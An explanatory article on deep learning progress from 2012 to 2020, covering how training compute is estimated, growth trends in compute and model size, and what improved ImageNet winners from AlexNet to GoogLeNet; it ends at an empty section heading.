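# Compute, Model Size and Algorithms in Deep Learning Progress, 2012 to 2020

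## What are training compute, parameters and data, and how are they counted?

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that uses neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose internal numbers a computer adjusts, example by example, until the outputs are right more often. Most histories date its modern period from AlexNet, an image classifier that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered in a competition in 2012. In 2020 the company OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. Between AlexNet and GPT-3, neural networks became far better at classifying images and predicting text, and the arithmetic used to train a leading model grew more than 600,000-fold. Researchers still disagree about how much of the improvement came from the extra arithmetic and how much from better methods. The main quantities in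 this debate are the size of a model, the amount of data it learns from and the number of operations its training takes.

### Training a network

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers and adds up the products. These stored numbers are the parameters, and the size of a model is the number of parameters it has. AlexNet has 60 million (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*), and the largest GPT-3 model has about 175 billion.

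Parameters start at random values, and training improves them by repeating a short cycle. In the forward pass, the network turns an example into a prediction, and a formula called the loss measures how bad the prediction is. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and calculates how much a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. The training program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It usually does this once per batch, a group of perhaps a few hundred examples. An epoch is one run through the whole training set, and AlexNet was trained for 90 epochs.

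Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications, used to train one model. It is an amount of work, whereas a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. A common larger unit is the petaflop/s-day, the work done in one day by a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Every parameter takes part in at least one multiplication for each example, so a network with twice as many parameters needs about twice the arithmetic per example. Doubling the number of examples or epochs also doubles training compute.

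By convention, training compute counts only the run that produced the final model. Epoch AI's guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* recommends leaving out trial runs because reproducing a model requires training only the final design, and because developers seldom report how much compute earlier versions used. Published figures therefore understate the compute a laboratory used to develop a model. Hernandez and Brown (2020) point out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the gap is widest when a program searched through many candidate designs before the final run.

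### ImageNet and its error rates

ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted under the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database of English, was the common benchmark for image classification in these years. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). However, a result reported "on ImageNet" usually refers to the smaller set used in a yearly competition. From 2012 that set had 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, plus 50,000 images for validation (checking a model during development) and 100,000 for the final test. Some of the classes are very similar, such as the 120 breeds of dog.

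The organisers gathered candidate pictures from search engines and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on whether each one showed a given object. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels. However, the workers judged only whether the object was present, and many photographs show several objects but have only one label.

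Researchers therefore report two error rates. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the model's first guess is not the official label. Top-5 error is the share for which the label is not among the model's five best guesses, so if the label is "cup", a model that guesses "table" first and "cup" second still counts as correct. Random guessing would give a top-1 error of 99.9% and a top-5 error of 99.5%. In the competition, the test labels were secret, and teams sent their predictions to a server for marking.

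### Next-word prediction, loss and perplexity

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Nobody has to label the training data, because the text already contains the correct next token at every position. This is one reason language models could grow so large.

The usual loss is cross-entropy. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1 and rises steeply as the probability falls. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens. Most image classifiers of the period were trained with the same formula, with the correct class in place of the next token.

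Perplexity is the exponential of this average. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with a toy language of three words, red, green and blue, and a test text of four reds followed by one blue. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 at every step has a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10, and a perplexity of exactly 3, the same as guessing at random among the three words. Another model has learned that red is common and gives it a probability of 0.8, with 0.1 each for green and blue. Its loss is 0.22 on each red and 2.30 on the blue, an average of 0.64, so its perplexity is e^0.64, or about 1.89. Although three words are still possible at every step, this model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among fewer than two equally likely words.

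Perplexities are higher on real text. Jurafsky and Martin trained simple word-counting models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on other articles from the newspaper. A model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, one that used the previous word had 170, and one that used the previous two words had 109.

Perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, because predicting a short fragment is easier than predicting a whole word. A lower perplexity usually goes with better results in translation or speech recognition, but does not guarantee them. The test text must also stay out of the training data, because a model that has already seen it will score better than it would on new text.

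### Two ways to count the operations

Few papers from this period report their training compute, so others have had to estimate it. The appendix to *AI and Compute* (2018), an OpenAI analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, describes two methods and uses AlexNet as a worked example of both.

One method counts the operations that the design of the network requires. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition) to process one image. Each multiply-add is two FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so a full cycle costs three times the forward pass alone:

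1.2 million images × 90 epochs × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

OpenAI gives the result as 4.7 × 10^17, and *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) uses the same value for AlexNet.

The other method starts from the hardware. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GTX 580s, a consumer model of graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip on which most deep learning runs. Each card could in theory perform 1.58 × 10^12 operations a second. No chip keeps up its theoretical peak, because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so the estimate includes a utilisation rate, here an assumed 33%:

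2 GPUs × 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

The two results are very close, partly because of the choice of 33% utilisation. In tests of image networks on single GPUs, Epoch AI measured utilisation between 30% and 75%, which would put AlexNet between 4.5 × 10^17 and 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP. Amodei and Hernandez aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of 2 to 3. The largest gap they published between the two methods is for neural architecture search, a project that trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design. Counting operations gave 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, and GPU time gave 2.8 × 10^21. When Epoch AI applied both methods to a handful of models, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7.

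Errors of this size hardly matter for a trend that spans five or six powers of ten, but they matter a good deal in a comparison of two models from the same year. Counting conventions can also differ without warning. Hernandez and Brown count a multiply-add as one operation in their table of image models, and their inputs for AlexNet give a total of about 2.7 × 10^17, little more than half the usual figure. Ratios within their table are unaffected, but its entries are not directly comparable with numbers from *AI and Compute*.

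### The rule C = 6ND

For most language models, the operation count can be calculated as C = 6ND, where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens processed in training, including repeats. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues derive the 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). In the forward pass, the model multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass does two calculations of about that size in every layer. One finds how the loss depends on the layer's parameters, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, which is needed to continue to the previous layer. Together they add 4 FLOP, for a total of 6.

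*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, applies the rule to every model in the GPT-3 family. For the largest, 6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens gives 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, compared with roughly 0.005 for AlexNet. The smallest has 125 million parameters, only about twice as many as AlexNet, but it was also trained on 300 billion tokens and took 2.25 × 10^20 FLOP, several hundred times AlexNet's total.

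GPT-3 is a transformer, an architecture from 2017 that uses an operation called attention to relate all positions in a text to one another. The formula omits the part of attention's computation that depends on the length of the text and not on the parameter count. The GPT-3 paper ignores this part because it is typically less than 10% of the total. Kaplan and colleagues also exclude the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, from N, since looking up a row in a table takes almost no arithmetic.

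A larger problem is that the rule assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter exactly once per token. Convolutional networks such as AlexNet apply the same small filters across the whole image and so use many parameters repeatedly. AlexNet performs about 12 multiply-adds per parameter for each image, so 6ND, with D counted in images instead of tokens, would give less than a tenth of its true compute. By contrast, mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, so N has to be the number of active parameters, as in *UberWeb* (2026). The rule remains the standard approximation for dense models, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses it.

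### Scaling and algorithmic progress

Scaling means using more parameters, more training data or more training compute while leaving the method unchanged. Hernandez and Brown define this more exactly, allowing a scaled-up old model the extra parameters that come with more compute, enough extra data to prevent overfitting (fitting the training examples so closely that the model does poorly on new ones) and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Algorithmic progress covers changes in architecture, optimisation or training method that give better results from the same resources.

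Researchers compare algorithmic progress with growth in compute by expressing improvements in algorithms as equivalent increases in compute. An innovation's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to bring the same improvement without it. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. For example, a training run that uses 100 times the FLOP of a 2012 model, with methods four times as efficient, has 400 times the effective compute.

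Some improvements, such as better data, do not fit neatly into this division, since better data need not mean more data. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) compares language models of 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 112 billion tokens, and finds that diverse, high-quality text leads to higher scores on tasks the models had not trained for. By the 6ND rule, each run takes about 8.7 × 10^20 FLOP, so the usual counts are the same for all of them. Selecting data for quality was already common before 2020. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, trained only on text from web pages whose links had earned at least three points from Reddit users. Erdil and Besiroglu measure data by the number of images, and in a model like theirs an improvement in quality would probably be counted as algorithmic progress.

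Better GPU software is just as hard to classify. Libraries such as cuDNN and cuBLAS provide fast versions of the routines neural networks use most. With a faster routine, the same chips finish a given run sooner, using the same number of FLOP, and the laboratory can do a bigger run next time. Erdil and Besiroglu count better software as algorithmic improvement. Hernandez and Brown leave it out of their efficiency measure, along with the gains from low-precision arithmetic, which stores each number in fewer bits. In a simple count of FLOP, most of the benefit appears as increased compute.

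The same is true of methods that let more chips work together on one model. According to OpenAI, spreading the training examples over more GPUs brought diminishing returns between 2014 and 2016, and very large runs were of limited value whatever the budget. Much larger batches and other new techniques then raised the limit. Hernandez and Brown observe that the number of GPUs in a run depends both on money and on the scientific question of how many can usefully work together. They could not separate the two, and their breakdown counts both as compute.

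## How fast did training compute and model size grow?

The best-known estimate of growth in training compute comes from Amodei and Hernandez's 2018 analysis for OpenAI. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between September 2012 and October 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. That period runs from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. At the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, compute would have risen only sixfold over the same five years.

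Later studies that covered more systems mostly found slower growth, with doubling times between about 4 and 10 months. The estimate depends on which systems and dates a study includes, and on which of AlphaGo Zero's operations it counts as training.

### The trend of 2018

Amodei and Hernandez divided the period into hardware eras. Before 2012, few researchers trained networks on GPUs. From 2012 to 2014, infrastructure for training on many GPUs was still rare, so most runs used one to eight GPUs and roughly 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Between 2014 and 2016, large runs used 10 to 100 GPUs, which were faster than earlier ones, and reached 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP. In 2016 and 2017, laboratories gained specialised chips, such as Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), and faster connections between chips. They also adopted methods that are easy to split across machines, such as neural architecture search.

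A 2019 addendum extended the data back to 1959 and found that training compute doubled about every two years until 2012, close to the pace of Moore's law. The older estimates are rougher and are meant to be accurate to within a factor of ten.

The analysis covers well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time, so its trend describes the largest training runs. Some of the most influential work needed far less compute. The original transformer of June 2017 took about 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 1/900 of the estimate for GNMT, the translation system Google had published nine months earlier.

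### A stall or two separate trends

In *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Lyzhov argued that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. Lyzhov added seven newer models and found that the compute used in the largest runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with around ten times between 2015 and 2018. To stay on the old trend line, a run in 2021 would have needed about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

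*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 systems from 1952 to 2022 and fits straight lines to the logarithm of their training compute. Training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. The paper also separates out unusually large runs, starting with an early version of AlphaGo in late 2015. This group initially used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the other systems, and its compute doubled about every 10 months.

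When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the period OpenAI studied, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, so the two studies agree about those years. Sevilla and colleagues suggest two explanations for the slower rate they found overall. A single trend may have slowed after 2017, or OpenAI may have mixed two trends, so that the jump to a new class of expensive projects made growth look faster than it was within either group. They prefer the second explanation, partly because company budgets rose sharply at that time.

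The evidence that the large systems form a separate group is fairly weak. The researchers first picked them out by eye and then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced the selection. Other thresholds give similar doubling times, from 10 to 12 months, but the group has only about 20 members. In one fit, the 95% interval runs from 8 to 26 months.

In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI dropped this grouping and defined frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Up to June 2020, compute grew 6.9-fold a year for frontier models (doubling every 4.3 months) and 3.2-fold a year (doubling every 7.2 months) for all notable models, a category that includes many small academic projects. Epoch AI also found strong evidence that frontier growth slowed to about 4.2-fold a year around 2018.

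Epoch AI's current headline figure for training compute is 4.4-fold growth a year since 2010, although the regression published with it gives 4.7-fold, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2. Either way, the doubling time is about five and a half months. The regression covers 428 notable models through 2025, so it does not measure growth before GPT-3 separately.

### How the end points change the rate

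The doubling time between two training runs is the number of months between them divided by the number of times compute doubled. Epoch AI's current table lists training compute of 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP for AlexNet, 6.6 × 10^21 for GNMT and 3.1 × 10^23 for GPT-3. From AlexNet to GNMT, compute grew 14,000-fold, which is 13.8 doublings in 48 months, or one about every 3.5 months.

| From | To | Growth | Months | Doubling time |
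|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, September 2012 | GNMT, September 2016 | 14,000-fold | 48 | 3.5 months |
| AlexNet, September 2012 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 660,000-fold | 92 | 4.8 months |
| GNMT, September 2016 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 47-fold | 44 | 7.9 months |

The estimated growth rate therefore almost exactly matches OpenAI's if the data end in 2016, but is less than half as high if they start in 2016.

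The middle row is the most reliable because it covers a longer period, so an error in one estimate changes the doubling time less. If the GPT-3 figure were wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the doubling time from AlexNet would still lie between 4.4 and 5.2 months. The other two rows depend on GNMT, whose compute estimate includes a large guess. OpenAI started from a documented run that used 96 GPUs for nine days, or about 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP. The production system used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but passed over it once instead of ten times, so its compute was 10 to 100 times higher. OpenAI multiplied the documented figure by about 32, the geometric mean of that range. Growth slows after GNMT at both ends of the range, with the doubling time rising from 4.0 to 6.1 months at the low end and from 3.1 to 11.3 months at the high end.

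Compute growth measured within a single family of models can be much faster. The table lists 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP for OpenAI's first GPT model in June 2018 and 1.9 × 10^21 for GPT-2 in February 2019. From the first GPT to GPT-3, compute doubled every 1.7 months. Much of this growth was catching up, since the first GPT used far less compute than the largest training runs of its time.

### The AlphaGo Zero entry

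If AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, it used about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's table now lists it at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/200 as much. Epoch AI seems to have revised the figure recently, since its 2024 analysis still left AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master out of some fits for being so large. That analysis also noted that most of their compute went into simulating games. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the database's documentation doesn't mention the revision.

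The most likely explanation is that the new figure leaves out the simulated games. During training, AlphaGo Zero played against itself, running its network many times to choose each move, and updated the network on positions from those games. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* describes calculating compute "via GPU-hours or backpropagation gradient updates". According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the organisation now prefers to count operations where it can, and for AlphaGo Zero the usual formula, which counts each example as three forward passes, covers only the updates.

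The published design of the program supports this explanation. According to Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, the network had 40 blocks of two convolutional layers, and DeepMind updated it on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. Each layer applies 256 filters, 3 points wide and 3 high, to 256 channels of input at each of the 361 points on the board:

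80 layers × 361 points × 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 × 2 ≈ 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP per position

3.4 × 10^10 × 3 × 3.1 million × 2,048 ≈ 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP

The result matches Epoch AI's entry to both digits, so the entry almost certainly counts the updates alone.

With the lower figure, training compute grew about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero instead of 300,000-fold, and the doubling time is 5.8 months. AlphaGo Zero is also no longer the largest run of its time, because GNMT had used ten times as much compute a year earlier. GNMT's 14,000-fold increase over AlexNet is then the largest by the end of 2017.

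The lower figure for AlphaGo Zero also removes the basis for the stall that Lyzhov reported. If AlphaGo Zero used 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, that was almost half as much compute as GPT-3, so the record hardly moved in two and a half years. If it used 6.5 × 10^20, GPT-3 used nearly 480 times as much, which would mean a doubling every 3.5 months. However, the current table contains an earlier plateau. The record rose only from 6.6 × 10^21 to 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP between GNMT in September 2016 and the end of August 2019, then rose 36-fold in the nine months to GPT-3. This plateau depends partly on the guess in the GNMT estimate. At the low end of OpenAI's range for GNMT, the record would have roughly quadrupled over those three years.

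The better figure depends on the question. DeepMind had to run the games to obtain its training data, so any measure of the resources behind the result should include them, and by that measure the 300,000-fold claim holds. The lower figure is more comparable with the entries for image classifiers, whose training data already existed. Even with the games included, AlphaGo Zero is a poor point from which to measure a trend, because it used far more compute than anything else at the time. It makes growth look faster before 2017 and slower afterwards.

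### What paid for the growth

Training compute can rise through faster chips, more chips working at once or longer runs. OpenAI's worked examples give all three quantities for several runs. VGG and Xception are image classifiers from Oxford and Google respectively, and the architecture search is the project with 12,800 small networks.

| Run | Chips | Peak speed of each (10^12 FLOP per second) | Days | Training compute (FLOP) |
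|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 2 | 1.58 | 5.5 | 5.0 × 10^17 |
| VGG, 2014 | 4 | 5.1 | 15 | 1.0 × 10^19 |
| Xception, 2016 | 60 | 8.5 | 30 | 4.5 × 10^20 |
| Architecture search, 2016 | 800 | 4.2 | 28 | 2.8 × 10^21 |

From AlexNet to Xception, the number of chips rose 30-fold, while speed and duration each rose between five- and sixfold. On a logarithmic scale, the extra chips account for half of the growth in compute. They account for about 70% of the growth from AlexNet to the architecture search, which used 400 times as many chips. Longer runs could not add much more after this, because the last two already took about a month.

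Faster chips contributed more by 2020. In Epoch AI's worked example, ImageGPT, an OpenAI image-generation model from that year, used about 2,500 GPU-days on Nvidia's V100 chip, which has a peak speed of 125 × 10^12 operations a second. That was about 230 times AlexNet's 11 GPU-days, and each chip's peak speed was 79 times as high. Part of the gain in speed came from storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. The V100 also cost far more than AlexNet's consumer cards, so the price per operation fell by much less than a factor of 79.

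Most of the growth therefore came from higher spending. Amodei and Hernandez concluded this in 2018, mainly crediting researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending.

If the compute available per dollar had doubled every two years, it would have risen 14-fold between AlexNet and GPT-3. Larger budgets would have had to supply the remaining factor of about 46,000. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3, which would put AlexNet at about $100, a plausible price for 11 days' use of a consumer graphics card. By this rough calculation, spending would account for about four fifths of the growth in training compute on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) points to a similar split in later years, with training costs growing 3.5-fold a year and compute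 for frontier language models fivefold.

Cost estimates for single training runs are too inconsistent to show a trend. Sevilla and colleagues collected estimates that include $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $12 million for AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II. By these estimates, AlphaGo Zero would have cost over seven times as much as GPT-3 while using less than half the compute. Amodei and Hernandez, by contrast, thought the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 had cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy.

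Budgets may also explain why growth slowed. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI suggests that early deep learning experiments used only a small part of the compute already available, so researchers could scale them up quickly on ordinary clusters. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. Epoch AI is not confident in this account, but it fits the cost figures. Sevilla and colleagues give other possible reasons, including the difficulty of dividing a very large model among many chips and the possibility that companies kept some large models secret. They also mention the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, but it came too late to explain a slowdown around 2018.

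### Growth in the number of parameters

Model size grew more slowly than training compute for most of the period. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* (2021) covers 139 systems and puts the doubling time at 18 to 24 months from 2000 until some point between 2016 and 2018. After that, the size of language models doubled every 4 to 8 months, though one passage in the article gives 3 to 5 months. These are estimates by eye from a scattered plot. The plot shows no visible jump in model size around 2012, when deep learning arrived.

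*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) fitted trends to a larger set of 238 models and placed the change in mid-2018. It found that model size doubled every 39 months before that date and every 4.2 months after it. The 39-month figure is longer than the earlier estimate mainly because it goes back to 1952.

The 4.2-month figure combines two groups of models. After GPT-3, which was ten times the size of any earlier language model, many developers built models with more than 70 billion parameters and many others stayed below 20 billion, but very few built models in between. Villalobos and colleagues call this the parameter gap. One possible cause is that a model of up to about 20 billion parameters can be trained on a single server with 8 or 16 GPUs, while a larger one has to be split across servers, which takes considerable engineering.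 Another is that developers who wanted to beat GPT-3 had to build something at least as large. Model size doubled every 8 months below the gap and showed no clear trend above it, so the 4.2-month figure is due in large part to the sudden appearance of a few very large models.

Training compute and parameter count can grow at different rates because compute also depends on how many examples a model processes and how often it uses each parameter per example. From AlexNet to GPT-3, the number of parameters rose about 2,900-fold, and training compute per parameter rose more than 200-fold. GPT-3 used about a twelfth as many FLOP per parameter for each token as AlexNet did for each image, but it processed 300 billion tokens, compared with AlexNet's 108 million images, counting repeats.

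Game-playing programs are an extreme case of small models that take a lot of compute to train. AlphaGo Zero's 80 layers have about 47 million parameters, fewer than AlexNet has, but the network uses each of them at all 361 points of the board and ran through millions of games. Even among similar models, a smaller one can take more compute than a larger one. In Epoch AI's table, the version of Nvidia's language model Megatron-LM with 1.2 billion parameters took 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, more than the 9.1 × 10^21 for the version with 8.3 billion.

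Model size accelerated around 2018, about three years after the jump in compute that Sevilla and colleagues found. Villalobos and colleagues suggest the cause was a change in the kind of model behind the largest runs. The large runs of 2015 to 2017 included several game-playing systems, which use a lot of compute for few parameters. Language models have many parameters for the compute they use, so when laboratories turned to them, the size of the largest models rose quickly.

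## What made ImageNet winners better from 2012 to 2017?

The winning top-5 error in the ImageNet competition fell from 15.3% in 2012 to 2.25% in 2017. The competition's training set stayed at about 1.3 million images, so more labelled data explains little of the improvement. Winning networks grew from 8 layers in 2012 to 152 in 2015 and took more compute to train. Their parameter counts did not rise consistently, and the 2015 winner had about as many parameters as AlexNet, the 2012 winner.

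The table below covers the winners and two other leading entries. Most teams entered an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks, so the table lists ensemble and single-network results separately. The last three columns describe a single network. Most error rates come from the original papers, but those for 2013 come from *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), and the 2016 result comes from ImageNet. The compute estimates are from Epoch AI.

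| Entry | Top-5 error, one network | Top-5 error, ensemble | Parameters | Multiply-adds per image | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 (1st) | 18.2% | 16.4%; 15.3% with extra data | 60 million | 0.75 billion | 4.7 × 10^17 |
| Clarifai, 2013 (1st) | 12.5% | 11.7%; 11.2% with extra data | – | – | – |
| ZFNet, 2013 | 16.1% | 14.8% | – | – | 5.3 × 10^17 |
| GoogLeNet, 2014 (1st) | 7.9% | 6.7% | 7 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 × 10^18 |
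| VGG, 2014 (2nd) | 7.0% | 7.3%; 6.8% after the contest | 138–144 million | 15.3–19.6 billion | 1.1–1.2 × 10^19 |
| ResNet-152, 2015 (1st) | 4.5% | 3.6% | 60 million | 11.3 billion | 1.0 × 10^19 |
| Trimps-Soushen, 2016 (1st) | – | 2.99% | – | – | – |
| SENet-154, 2017 (1st) | 3.8% | 2.25% | – | – | – |

A dash means these sources don't give the figure. The parameter counts for GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 are sums over the layers listed in their papers. The single-network results are only roughly comparable because the teams tested differently. AlexNet's result averages predictions over 10 crops (cut-out squares) of each image, GoogLeNet's averages them over 144, and SENet-154's uses one larger crop.

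### AlexNet

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a channel, a map of where its pattern occurs in the image. In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input. The 2012 runner-up used hand-designed image features and had an error of 26.2%.

Krizhevsky and colleagues tested several parts of the design separately, including the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Earlier networks used curves such as tanh, which flatten out for large inputs and slow training. On a set of small images, a four-layer network with ReLU reached 25% training error six times faster than the same network with tanh. Without ReLU, they could not have experimented with such large networks, so this algorithmic improvement had much the same effect as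 extra compute.

GPUs made it feasible to train AlexNet, and using two of them also lowered its error. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers put half of the filters on each. The resulting network's top-5 error was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a network trained on one card with half as many filters in most convolutional layers. This comparison understates the benefit of doubling the network, because the smaller version kept its largest layers at full size.

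"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" reports no training run on fewer than 1.2 million images, so it does not isolate the effect of dataset size. Earlier labelled collections were far smaller, typically with tens of thousands of images. One run with more data gives some indication of the effect. A network with one extra layer, trained first on 15 million ImageNet images in 22,000 categories, had an error of 16.6% instead of 18.2%.

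The 1.2 million training images were too few to train 60 million parameters without overfitting, so the researchers used data augmentation and dropout. Data augmentation creates altered copies of the training images, here by cutting out random patches, mirroring them and shifting their colours. Without the patches, the researchers would have needed a much smaller network. The colour shifts alone lowered top-1 error by more than one point. Dropout sets each output in two of the fully connected layers to zero with a probability of one half, so that no unit can rely on particular others. It roughly doubled the number of training steps needed. Without dropout, the network overfitted substantially, but the paper gives no error rate for that case.

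When the paper measures an effect on error, it is usually one or two points, whereas AlexNet beat the runner-up by almost 11 points. Some of these effects may be specific to AlexNet. Normalising activity across neighbouring channels lowered its top-5 error by 1.2 points, but Simonyan and Zisserman found no benefit from this step in their network two years later. Most of AlexNet's lead probably came from learning image features from a large dataset, which required several of these ingredients together.

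Krizhevsky and colleagues, whose network's size was limited mainly by memory and training time, wrote that results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Depth also mattered, since removing any of the middle convolutional layers lowered top-1 accuracy by about two points, even though those layers hold very few of the parameters. In a later epilogue, they credited the progress up to 2015 to better hardware, more layers and many technical advances.

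### Finer filters in 2013

The leading networks of 2013 were similar in design to AlexNet. ZFNet, by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, used smaller filters in the first layer, 7 pixels wide instead of 11, and moved them 2 pixels at a time instead of 4, so it sampled the image more finely. Its single-network error was about two percentage points lower than AlexNet's, with only 13% more training compute. Clarifai, Zeiler's company, won that year's competition with an ensemble and reached 12.5% error with a single network.

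### VGG and GoogLeNet

The two best entries of 2014 had similar error rates but very different designs. VGG, from Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, kept AlexNet's general design but added layers and used only 3×3 filters. Three 3×3 layers in a row cover the same area as one 7×7 layer, but with C channels they need 27C² parameters instead of 49C², and they apply ReLU three times instead of once.

Simonyan and Zisserman used the same training method for versions of their network with different depths. Top-5 error fell from 10.4% with 11 layers to 9.9% with 13 and 8.8% with 16, then levelled off at 9.0% with 19. Going from 11 to 19 layers added only 8% to the parameter count, so the gain came much more from depth than from size.

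*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network made mostly of Inception modules. Each module applies 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters in parallel, along with a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood. It then joins the outputs as channels, so the next module can use patterns of several sizes.

Large filters are expensive when the input has many channels, so each module first compresses its input with 1×1 filters, which mix the channels at a single position. In the first module, the input is a 28×28 grid with 192 channels, and the module applies 32 filters of size 5×5. Applying them directly would take:

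28 × 28 × 5 × 5 × 192 × 32 ≈ 120 million multiply-adds

If the module first compresses the input to 16 channels, the two steps together take:

28 × 28 × (192 × 16 + 5 × 5 × 16 × 32) ≈ 12 million multiply-adds

GoogLeNet also saves parameters at the end of the network. In VGG, the last convolutional layers produce a 7×7 grid with 512 channels, and a fully connected layer with about 103 million parameters links all of these values to 4,096 units. GoogLeNet averages each of its 1,024 final channels over the grid and connects the averages to the 1,000 classes, which takes about one million parameters. Replacing fully connected layers with averaging improved top-1 accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points.

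GoogLeNet has about 7 million parameters according to the list of layers in its paper, or about a ninth of AlexNet's 60 million, though Szegedy and colleagues state that it has twelve times fewer. But it performs twice as many operations per image as AlexNet and took about three times as much compute to train fully. When Hernandez and Brown retrained both networks, GoogLeNet reached AlexNet's accuracy in an eleventh of the epochs and with 4.3 times less compute. This was an early step in the 44-fold efficiency gain they measured up to 2019.

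The 16-layer version of VGG has about 20 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet, performs 10 times as many operations per image and used 8 times as much training compute (1.2 × 10^19 FLOP against 1.5 × 10^18). In the competition, GoogLeNet's ensemble had an error of 6.7% and VGG's 7.3%. Simonyan and Zisserman improved VGG's training after the competition and got 7.0% from a single network, compared with 7.9% for a single GoogLeNet. However, when both networks' predictions were averaged over 10 crops of each image, VGG's error was 9.3% and GoogLeNet's 9.2%. VGG's extra size and compute therefore improved accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

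Most of VGG's parameters add very little to its compute. Its fully connected layers contain about 124 million of its 138 million parameters but account for less than 1% of its operations.

Szegedy and colleagues concluded that recent progress came mainly from new ideas and better architectures, not just from hardware, data and larger models. GoogLeNet supports this view, but its competition result also depended on a lot of computation at test time. One GoogLeNet with one crop per image had an error of 10.1%. Reaching 6.7% took seven networks, each run on 144 crops, or 1,008 forward passes per image.

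### Batch normalisation

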